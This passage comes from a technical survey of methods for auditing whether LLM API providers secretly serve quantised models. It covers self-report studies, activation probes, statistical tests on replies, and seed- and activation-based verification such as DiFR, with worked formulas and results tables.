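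- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) covers a different setting, the sampling temperature. Models judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's.

Poon and Xu (2025), in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*, reached the opposite conclusion. They report that many models, including versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama, could accurately detect their own compression, especially after seeing reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples revealed the answers and that the study had no chance baseline, since a model that always answered "quantised" would be right about every quantised copy. The later studies are stronger evidence because they included unquantised models, and they found no reliable self-report.

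Models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their own activations, so a general inability to do so does not explain the failure. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of the sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting some activations to zero. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the affected sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. None had been trained for the task.

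Quantisation, by contrast, affects every token, including those of the question, so the model has no undisturbed text to compare with. Fornasiere and colleagues also drew new random values for their noise, while rounding leaves the same error in the weights throughout. Their result makes it plausible that models need undisturbed text for comparison, but they did not test quantisation.

### One adapter for three precisions

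Izawa and colleagues then trained the models to report the mark. They used LoRA, which normally gives each model its own set of added matrices, called an adapter. Here the 16-bit original and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies all shared one:

1. All three versions received the same prompt, which contained an ordinary question, the 16-bit model's answer to it, and then a question such as "What is your weight bit-width?"
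2. The correct answer depended on the version: 16, 8 or 4 bits.
3. Training changed only the shared adapter θ, to minimise the average of −log P(correct answer | prompt, *W*ₚ, θ) over all prompts and all three precisions *p*. *W*ₚ stands for the frozen weights at precision *p*.

The prompt and the adapter were the same for all three versions, so only the frozen weights could change the answer. If the differences between those weights had no effect, the model would give the same answer all three times and be right once. As a check, the researchers repeated the training with three identical 16-bit models labelled differently, and accuracy never rose above 33%.

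With the real copies, accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and reached 100% on all 80 wordings of the question, including 20 kept out of training. The models had therefore lacked a way to turn the mark into an answer, and a small adapter supplied one.

The adapter did not work on copies made in other ways. With it attached, 8-bit copies made with AWQ or round-to-nearest always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also dropped sharply on GPTQ copies with group sizes of 64 and 256. A new adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ copies gave perfect results on the copies it had trained on but still failed on the others.

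The explanation based on fixed rounding errors predicts this. Another method or group size rounds many weights differently, which pushes the hidden states in a different direction. An adapter that checks only for the push from GPTQ could miss the one from AWQ and answer "16-bit", as it learned to do when there is no push. This is the worst kind of mistake for a customer, because an 8-bit model would report that it was unquantised.

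### A label for a mark, or a sense of being quantised?

The trained models' other answers also suggest that they had learned labels for particular marks. On the earlier self-report test, they named their bit-width more accurately, with Qwen3-8B right more than 80% of the time. But when asked whether they were quantised or modified, they said yes more often at every precision, including 16 bits. A model that understood its own state should be able to infer from its 16-bit weights that it is not quantised.

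In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain why even perfect answers would not show that a model introspects. They set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the prompt, and the model must represent those states as its own. The shared adapter meets the first condition, because the prompts were identical, but not necessarily the second. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden state exceeds some threshold, which could be very accurate without any self-monitoring.

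Izawa and colleagues go further and say that quantisation has no universal trace. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they trained on only one or two quantisation methods. They adapted their technique from *Introspection Adapters*, in which Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter across hundreds of versions of a model, each fine-tuned to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. That adapter could also describe habits in models fine-tuned in quite different ways, and it improved as the training examples became more varied. An adapter trained on dozens of quantisation methods might likewise find a trace they share.

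It might also find nothing, because the model already represents the meaning of a habit such as playing down fire risks, but a rounding error may have no such meaning. Izawa and colleagues suggest having the model memorise what its unquantised state looks like and report any departure from it. This could work for a shift in any direction, but fine-tuning would also cause a departure, so the model would still need to distinguish quantisation from fine-tuning.

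The near-perfect probes have similar limits. Izawa and colleagues tested nothing below four bits, and each probe distinguished only among three versions seen in training. They also calibrated every GPTQ and AWQ copy on the same text, so it isn't clear whether the mark would change with a different calibration sample. Anyone who can record a suspect model's hidden states can usually read the bit-width from its files anyway. A probe would be more useful if a provider shared some internal values while keeping the weights private, but the investigator would then have to guess which quantised copies to train it on.

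### Reporting precision at two bits

Dai and Fan trained a model to name formats below four bits. They added 256 neurons to each of the last 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers and trained only those. The model then named q5_K, q4_K, q3_K and q2_K correctly every time, but it could not distinguish q8_0 from the three floating-point formats, and its overall accuracy was 61%. Even in q2_K, where the unmodified model produced only garbage when it answered freely, the activations still carried a readable mark of the format.

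Dai and Fan designed a signal by hand to distinguish the finer formats. They placed an unused token near the start of every conversation and chose its values so that each format would round them differently. For example, a value one third as large as the biggest in its block barely changes in q4_K and q2_K, but in q3_K it moves by about 8% of that biggest value. An added attention head carries the resulting pattern to later tokens, where the trained neurons turn it into the name of a format. Qwen3-1.7B named the right format in 99.9% of 3,128 trials, and Llama-3.2-3B in 98.9%.

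This is a planted configuration fingerprint that the model can report in words, but it is no more general than the shared adapter. Q4_K_M, a popular mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit formats, was not among the nine. One trained version of Qwen3-1.7B usually labelled it q4_K, and another always labelled it a 16-bit format. The answers also depend on how the hardware and software do the arithmetic. On three set-ups other than the one Dai and Fan trained for, the models' answers were correct in only 44% to 78% of trials.

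A provider could also leave the special token out of the conversation. When Dai and Fan did this and made the models choose among the nine formats, Qwen was right in only 31 of 216 trials and Llama in 48. Qwen's free-form answers became gibberish.

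## Can text alone reveal that a provider serves a quantised model?

Several tests compare a service's replies with those of an unquantised version of the model. They can often detect a 4-bit copy from a few hundred replies, but they frequently miss 8-bit copies. Customers usually can't use methods that require reading the service's hidden states or inserting a special token into its conversations, and asking the model for its precision doesn't work.

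### How much text does a test need?

Let p(t) be the probability that the reference model gives to a token t, and q(t) the probability that the quantised copy gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two models:

d = Σ q(t) ln(q(t) / p(t))

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is measured in nats and is zero if both models give every token the same probability. If the original answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the copy answers "red" 66% of the time and "blue" 34%, the divergence is about 0.0076 nats.

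For each token in the service's replies, an ideal test computes ln(q(t)/p(t)) and adds it to a running total. As Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, explain, the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. If the service runs the quantised copy, the total therefore rises by an average of d per token. If the service runs the reference, the chance that the total ever reaches ln(1/α) is at most α. An investigator who accepts a false positive rate of α can stop when the total reaches ln(1/α), which takes about this many tokens:

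n ≈ ln(1/α) / d

With d = 0.01 and α = 0.01, this is 4.6/0.01, or about 460 tokens. The number varies between audits, with a standard deviation of about 300 tokens in this case.

| Divergence per token | Tokens needed at α = 0.01 | Replies of 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 154 |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 1,535 |

At d = 0.01, a 30-token reply provides 0.3 nats of evidence on average, which typically raises the odds of quantisation by a factor of only 1.35. This helps explain why Izawa and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on single replies.

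To run the ideal test, the investigator must know both p and q, which requires the sampling settings and the weights of both the reference model and the exact quantised copy. Investigators rarely know which quantisation method a provider would use, so in practice they test for any difference from the reference, which requires more text.

The task is also harder with only sampled text. Price and colleagues studied how many queries it takes to measure the total variation distance between two models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For replies of n tokens, with K possible tokens at each step and an error of ε, their method needs on the order of n/ε² queries if the service returns probabilities and n²K/ε² if it returns only samples. With 50-token replies and 20 possible tokens, the method needs 1,000 times as many queries when it has only samples, ignoring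 constants and logarithmic factors.

They prefer this distance partly because the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite. If a service samples from the 30 most likely tokens and the reference from the top 20, a single token outside the top 20 would show that the two differ, even if they differ only in their settings and not in their weights.

A provider can also send only some of its requests to a quantised copy. When single replies from the two models are hard to tell apart, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the copy's share of replies. If one reply in five comes from the copy, the investigator needs about 25 times as much text, or 11,500 tokens instead of 460.

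### Classifiers and benchmark scores

Cai and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise a quantised model from a single text. They made two 8-bit copies, one floating-point (FP8) and one integer (INT8), of each of four models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 texts from each version. On new texts, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. In earlier work, the same set-up had distinguished different models about 98% of the time.

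A classifier that was right 51% of the time could still be useful with enough text, but it would need about 13,500 replies before its results typically differed significantly from chance at the 1% level.

Benchmark scores didn't reliably reveal the 8-bit copies either. On MMLU, the FP8 copies of five models scored within half a percentage point of their originals, and one scored slightly higher than its original. On GPQA-Diamond, the FP8 copy of Llama-3-70B scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%. Temperature also affects scores, so a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a low score on that setting.

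A score also hides changed answers when gains and losses cancel out, as they did in the 4-bit copy of Clef.

By contrast, checking for identical replies would have flagged every provider that Cai and colleagues tested. They sent 100 prompts to commercial services with greedy decoding and ran the same models themselves, and the services' replies never matched their own exactly.

### Comparing two sets of replies

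Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of replies instead:

1. They choose 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and ask for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. They collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the service and ten from the reference, all at temperature 1.
3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token.
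4. They compute a score called the maximum mean discrepancy. It is the average similarity within the reference replies, plus the average similarity within the service's replies, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.
5. They repeat the calculation 1,000 times on two sets that both come from the reference. The service fails if its score is among the highest 5% of these.

Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 of the 50 positions on average, while a reply from the service and one from the reference agree at 11. The score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. If the two sources were identical, the score would be zero on average.

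Counting matching positions works better than looking for identical replies, because long replies sampled at temperature 1 are almost never identical. On Llama-3-8B, a test that counted only identical replies detected an NF4 copy 5% of the time, compared with 93% for the test that counted matching positions. However, that test checks each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, it can't distinguish a model that writes "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half from one that writes "red van" half the time and "blue car" the other half.

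The table shows the test's power, which is how often it detected a quantised copy, with about 250 replies from each side. The test wrongly flagged the original in 4% to 7% of trials.

| Model | NF4 (4 bits) | INT8 (8 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 36% |
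| Gemma-2-9B | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |

Whether the test detects quantisation depends on the model and the prompts as well as the bit-width. It detected most 8-bit copies of Llama-3-8B but almost none of Llama-3.1-8B, and it rarely detected even the 4-bit Gemma. With French passages as prompts, it detected the 8-bit Llama-3-8B every time, but with English passages it did so only 11% of the time.

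Those figures come from comparing tokens, but many services return only characters. Comparing characters reduced the test's power on Llama-3-8B to 38% at four bits and 30% at eight. Collecting five times as many replies raised it to 100% and 96%.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the test for real services. It counts a provider as honest if it serves either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, uses a false positive rate of 1%, and adds coding and chat prompts for the 8B models. It detected the 4-bit copies of all four Llama models every time. It detected the 8-bit copies of both 70B models more than 90% of the time, but detected those of Llama-3.1-8B only 12% of the time and never detected those of Llama-3-8B.

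The 4-bit results may overstate how easily text reveals a well-made 4-bit copy. The NF4 copies of both 8B models solved none of the coding problems, although the originals solved 17% and 67%, and the Llama-3.1-8B copy produced nonsense such as long runs of exclamation marks. Many other 4-bit copies work far better, so their text should be harder to distinguish from the original's.

The test also can't show that quantisation caused a difference, because other changes can cause one too. In separate trials on three models, it detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97% of the time. Cai and colleagues add that running the same model on different software can produce a large score.

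They also studied a provider that mixes replies from the original model and an INT8 copy. For the larger Llama models, the test's power dropped to about its false positive rate when 20% of the replies came from the copy. The square rule predicts a large drop in this case. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the copy.

### Ranking one reply against a hundred

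Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, and a provider could notice the pattern and answer with the full-precision model. The test from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sends each prompt only once:

1. The investigator takes 100 prompts from real conversations with a chatbot and gets one reply to each from the service, with a limit of 30 tokens.
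2. The investigator runs the reference model locally and generates 100 replies to each prompt.
3. The reference model ranks the whole vocabulary at every step of every reply. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
4. The investigator finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 80 of them, its position is 0.8. A random number breaks ties.
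5. If the service runs the reference model, the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A copy that picks unlikely tokens too often would have too many positions near 1.

To measure how uneven the positions are, the test sorts them into r₁, r₂, … rₙ and compares them with evenly spaced values:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The investigator rejects the service if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time with an honest provider.

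Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a quantised copy from zero to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, while a useless one would score about 0.05 because it would flag 5% of services by mistake. The table compares the rank test with Gao and colleagues' method, with each limited to 100 requests to the service.

| Quantised copy | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' test |
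|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test detected 4-bit copies fairly well, but it did no better than random guessing on the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Coding prompts made the 4-bit Gemma harder to detect, lowering the rank test's score to 0.136. Mathematics prompts raised the score on the 8-bit Llama to 0.253.

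The comparison is fair in paid requests but not in computing, because the rank test used 10,000 local replies per audit, a hundred times as many as Gao and colleagues' test. The rank test handles formatting differences better. One service dropped the space at the start of its replies, which moved every later character by one position and made Gao and colleagues' test reject the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that test's rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

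### A test that tolerates quantisation

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect providers that send some requests to a different model. It is meant to ignore changes an honest provider might make, such as using a different temperature or default system prompt from the investigator's, or discouraging the model from repeating itself. It also treats 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate.

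The test sends 200 prompts and runs the claimed model on each reply to get the probability p of each token. A token's surprisal is −ln p. The test adds up the surprisal of the whole reply, subtracts the total expected under the claimed model, and divides by the standard deviation. If the expected total is 30 nats with a standard deviation of 6, a reply totalling 51 nats scores z = (51 − 30)/6 = 3.5.

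The test then picks the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero, which removes any shift that affects the whole batch. Finally, it counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit on this count, Mei and colleagues generate replies locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they find the count that honest audits stay within 95% of the time, and they use the highest of these counts as the limit.

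Fitting the temperature could hide much of the effect of quantisation. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found that quantisation shrinks the margins roughly in proportion. Raising the temperature also shrinks them in proportion, so fitting an unknown temperature would remove this part of the change.

The test is much better at detecting other models. When a substitute supplied 10% of replies, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When the rank test and Gao and colleagues' test had to accept the same range of configurations, both tests never detected the main substitute on short replies when it supplied 10% of them.

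Mei and colleagues also ran the test on services that use 4-bit floating-point (FP4) weights. Three services serving Qwen3.8-27B almost always passed. Five serving Gemma-4-31B passed on replies of up to 30 tokens, but the test flagged them in 2% to 53% of audits on replies of up to 400 tokens.

The low precision may not have caused those flags. Four of the five Gemma services ignored the requested temperature, and the one flagged at the highest rate also added its own system prompt. The only one that did neither failed 13.5% of audits, while a service that ignored the temperature but did not state its precision failed 13.4%.

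### Short answers and random sequences

The tests that use the reference model's probabilities all need its weights, so they cannot be used on closed models. The test that Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* needs only a trusted service that offers the same model. They ask both services to choose from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, using five questions and 250 requests in total. For each question they calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between the two sets of answers if the models were the same. They then combine the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005.

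The method had high detection rates across 240 pairs of different models and cost less than five US cents per audit for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. They do not report tests on quantised copies. If rounding raised an answer's probability from 60% to 66%, even the ideal test would need about 600 answers to detect the change at the 1% level, so 250 requests would probably be too few. A change from 60% to 80% would need only about 50 answers.

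FLIPS, the configuration fingerprint by Richardeau and colleagues, asks for longer random output:

1. The investigator chooses two tokens, such as "car" and "sun", and asks the model for 500 of them in random order.
2. Software converts the reply into zeros and ones and computes 57 statistics. Of these, 31 come from a standard set of tests for random number generators. The others include the length of the sequence and how often it switches between the two symbols.
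3. A classifier made of decision trees learns from 300 sequences for each known configuration.
4. To identify a service, the investigator collects 32 sequences and combines the classifier's probabilities. The classifier first picks the model, and a second one picks the configuration of that model.

Language models are poor at producing random sequences. For most pairs of tokens, the model made one token more than twice as likely as the other at more than three quarters of the steps, so the pattern depends mostly on the model and its settings rather than on the random draw.

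Richardeau and colleagues tested 237 configurations of 25 models, with different temperatures and system prompts. Four of the models also had 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (NF4) copies. FLIPS identified the exact configuration 60% of the time with eight sequences, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64.

At temperature 1 with no system prompt, it correctly identified 86.6% of samples from the 4-bit copies and 60.7% from the 8-bit ones. The average for unquantised models in the same setting was 71.5%, so the 4-bit copies were easier to recognise than a typical original.

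Richardeau and colleagues also report that FLIPS gets the precision wrong 19% as often as a random choice among the 237 configurations would. That works out at about 5% of samples, but only four of the models had a quantised version to be confused with. FLIPS rarely mistakes one model for another, so nearly all of these errors must come from those four models, and it probably got their precision wrong in about one sample in six.

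A provider may also use a configuration that isn't in the investigator's library. To test whether FLIPS could detect this, Richardeau and colleagues left out 23 configurations at a time and trained it to label unfamiliar ones as "unseen". FLIPS correctly labelled 41% of the samples from unseen configurations, but only 23% of the samples it labelled "unseen" came from such configurations. In 1,000 samples, about 96 of them unseen, it would label about 39 of the unseen samples correctly and about 133 others "unseen" by mistake.

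For 91% of the unseen samples, the closest match in the library differed from the true configuration in only one respect, such as precision or temperature. FLIPS could therefore mistake an unfamiliar 4-bit copy for the full-precision original. An investigator would need a library that includes every quantised copy a provider is likely to use. A provider could also easily recognise the prompt, and Richardeau and colleagues assume that providers don't try to cheat.

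These figures replace much higher ones from the paper's first version, which reported 96% accuracy with eight sequences. The software had filled in missing statistics with the average for the same configuration, calculated before splitting the data into training and test sets, so these averages leaked the test labels. Without them, the original method was right only 25% of the time. The current version includes several improvements.

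### Reference weights and lower bit-widths

The table shows what each test needs besides the service's replies. None of the tests needs the service's cooperation, unlike checks that rely on shared sampling seeds. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes those checks from comparisons of whole distributions.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Requests per audit | Lowest precision tested |
|---|---|---|---|
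| Gao and colleagues' test | Replies from the reference | 250 | 4 bits |
| Rank test | The reference's weights | 100 | 4 bits |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | 200 | 4 bits |
| Miao and colleagues' test | Replies from a trusted service | 250 | No quantised copies |
| FLIPS | 300 sequences from each known configuration | 32 | 4 bits |

No test in the table has results at three or two bits, but perplexity gives a rough estimate of how many tokens a test would need. If the text used to measure perplexity resembled the original model's own output, the rise in the logarithm of perplexity would be close to the divergence per token. AWQ's 3-bit copy of OPT-6.7B raised perplexity from 10.86 to 11.39, a logarithmic rise of about 0.05 nats (ln(11.39/10.86)). FidelityQ's 2-bit copy of LLaMA-2-7B raised it from 5.47 to 6.62, or about 0.19 nats. At these rates, the ideal test would need about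 100 tokens for the 3-bit copy and 24 for the 2-bit one.

This method is unreliable when the change is small. Duan's 7-bit copy of Gemma had a lower perplexity than the original, which would imply an impossible negative divergence. The two estimates also assume the investigator has the exact quantised copy. Even so, they suggest a good 2-bit copy should be much easier to detect from its text than the 8-bit copies these tests often missed.

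## What can be checked when seeds or internal values are shared?

If a provider shares the random seed behind each reply, or some of the values its model computed while generating it, an investigator who has the original weights can replay a particular reply and check it token by token. This is much easier than collecting hundreds of replies and comparing their statistics.

### Why an exact rerun fails

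The simplest check would be to run the same model with the same prompt and seed and see whether the reply is identical. The reply often differs even when the provider is honest, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows the effect in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

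Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines, which found that replies differ mainly because the load on a server varies, which changes the batch size. In one of the company's tests, which *DiFR* cites, 1,000 greedy runs of a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the same prompt produced 80 different replies.

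According to *LLM-42* (2026), two runs nearly always choose the same next token as long as their texts so far are identical. An investigator can keep the texts identical by feeding the provider's finished reply into the reference model and checking whether the model would choose the same token at each position. This is also faster than generating a new reply, often by a factor of three to five, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

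Engineers can also remove the noise at its source by making the code add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines published code that does this, and the popular programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted the approach. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on bit-exact results, where a dispute can be settled by rerunning the model and checking whether the outputs are identical. But a fixed order uses less of the chip's parallelism, and it helps only if both sides use the same hardware and software.

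Cryptographic proofs avoid the rerun, but they are slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one proof for Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, most of it spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights, but the proof covered only a sample of five of the calculation's 163 chunks.

### Replaying the random choice

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, accepts that honest runs differ slightly and measures by how much. It relies on a way of sampling called Gumbel-max, which vLLM already uses:

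1. The seed determines a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts it into noise, *g* = −ln(−ln *u*).
2. The provider's software adds the noise to the logits, after multiplying it by the temperature T, and outputs the token with the highest total, ℓ + T*g*. With fresh noise each time, this chooses every token exactly as often as softmax says it should.
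3. The investigator feeds the reply into the reference model, recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
4. The score for a position is the total of the investigator's token minus the total of the provider's token, using the reference model's logits for both. If the tokens match, the score is zero.
5. The investigator caps very large scores, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

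The table shows one position at temperature 1 with a vocabulary of three tokens. The quantised copy has slightly different logits but receives the same noise.

| Token | Noise | Reference logit | Reference total | Copy's logit | Copy's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| blue | 0.67 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| green | −0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

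The reference model outputs "blue" and the copy outputs "red", so this position scores 2.27 − 2.09 = 0.18. Without the seed, "red" would look normal, because the reference model gives it the highest probability of the three, 53%. If the provider had returned "green", the score would have been 1.96.

When two honest parties share the same noise, small differences between their logits rarely change the sampled token. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) point out in *Gumbel Substitution* that the parties can disagree only if the two highest totals of logit plus noise are within twice the largest difference between their logits. In the example, some logit would have to change by at least 0.09 to change the token. With shared noise, every sampled token therefore has a margin over the runner-up, as in greedy decoding.

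### How many tokens does it take?

*DiFR* tested three models on 2,000 chat prompts, and most runs used about 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The reference ran in vLLM on H200 graphics processors with 16-bit weights. For the 4-bit copies, the researchers used bitsandbytes on the two 8-billion-weight models and a ready-made W4A16 copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The table shows how often the provider's token matched the investigator's when both should have used the same seed.

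| Provider's set-up | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| A100 processor instead of H200 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software instead of vLLM | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit weights (FP8) | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 8-bit cache (FP8) | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Honest runs agreed on over 98% of tokens in most set-ups. Even with the wrong seed, more than three quarters of the tokens matched, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that the sampling noise can't change the choice. Matches at those positions reveal little about the seed, so the test has to average over many tokens.

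The next table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.501 |
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |

At 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was above 0.999. That figure covers all thresholds, including ones with many false positives. For only those thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, the score was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is still chance.

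Differences in hardware or software can make small changes harder to detect. For the two 8-billion-weight models, switching chips or software hardly affected the results. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, an honest run in the Hugging Face software matched the reference less often than the 8-bit copy did. Once the researchers counted such runs as honest, the test had trouble detecting the 8-bit cache. It could still detect 4-bit weights, probably because the 4-bit copy more often produced tokens that the reference's settings would have excluded as too unlikely (1.1% of the time, against 0.2% for the Hugging Face run). When both sides used the same chip and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change.

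The noise floor therefore depends partly on which set-ups someone decides to count as honest. As a shortcut, *DiFR* suggests running the reference with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit cache, and tolerating any service that differs from the original reference by no more than the changed version does.

### Evidence from a working network

Fanucci and El Hassani used shared noise on an open network that pays strangers to generate text for training a 9-billion-weight model. They counted matches only at positions where no token had a probability of 99% or more. In their laboratory tests, match rates for honest runs differed by at most 0.06 percentage points across five types of graphics card. Copies with FP8 weights matched at 96.3% to 97.0% of the counted positions, and W4A16 copies matched at about 85.5%.

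The match rate also limits how different the two models can be. If D is the total variation distance between their probabilities for the next token, then

D ≤ P(mismatch) ≤ 2D / (1 + D)

A mismatch rate of 14.5% therefore means that the average distance is between about 8% and 14.5%. The investigator learns this without seeing any of the provider's probabilities.

The sampling method affects how well the test works. A common alternative to Gumbel-max lines up the tokens' probabilities from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. A small change to one early token's probability shifts the boundaries of all the later intervals, so honest runs disagree more often. With this method, the test distinguished FP8 weights from honest runs in a single reply with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.98 to 0.997 for Gumbel-max.

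An 8-bit cache was practically undetectable in a single reply, with an AUC of 0.55. But *DiFR* detected an 8-bit cache by averaging over thousands of tokens and using the size of each difference as well as the number of mismatches.

The network pays only for tokens that match, but this alone would not discourage quantisation. On one consumer graphics card, a W4A16 copy generated text so quickly that it would have earned 59% more per second despite its mismatches. The network therefore rejects replies with a match rate below 90%, which usually excludes 4-bit copies but allows 8-bit ones.

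### Checking services that don't share seeds

Greedy decoding uses no random noise, so an investigator can apply Token-DiFR to any open model that a service will run at temperature 0. *DiFR* tested five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of a 16-bit model and one with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised FP8 and scored close to a local FP8 copy.

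Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A low score isn't conclusive either, because a dishonest provider could run the full model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Checking ordinary sampled replies requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. The researchers have not tested services that use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They propose a version of the test for these services, but the provider would have to record how it chose each token.

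### Comparing hidden states

A matching token says little about the model that produced it, but rounding changes the hidden states even when the token stays the same. Activation-DiFR, also from *DiFR*, compares these states directly. Sending all 4,096 numbers of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state for every token would take far too much data, so the provider sends a compressed version:

1. Both sides use a shared seed to create the same random matrix P, whose *k* rows are perpendicular directions of length one.
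2. The provider computes *f* = P*a* from its hidden state *a* and sends the *k* numbers in *f* along with the reply.
3. The investigator runs the reference model on the same text and computes *f̂* = P*â* in the same way.
4. The score is the distance ‖*f* − *f̂*‖. A larger distance means that the two hidden states differ more.

Random directions preserve relative distances well on average. If the hidden states have 4,096 numbers and *k* is 8, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 512. Honest noise and quantisation error both shrink by this factor, so an investigator can still tell them apart.

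For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, the AUC was 0.991 from one token and above 0.999 from two. The 8-bit cache needed about 16 tokens. These figures are slightly inflated, because the method also gave an AUC of 0.85 for a wrong seed, which cannot affect the hidden states for a given text. The researchers explain that their honest runs came from several set-ups while each altered run came from one, so a classifier can learn to recognise the hardware. At false positive rates below 1%, the wrong seed was no longer detectable, but four tokens were still enough to identify the 4-bit copy perfectly.

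TOPLOC, an earlier method, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, packed into a polynomial to save space. It originally used one threshold for every model, and *DiFR* reports that this was too coarse to detect quantisation. The table compares the two methods after the researchers tuned the thresholds for each model. It shows how much data each method needs to detect an 8-bit cache in 32 tokens with an AUC of 0.999, again counting only false positive rates below 1%.

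| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, investigator on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

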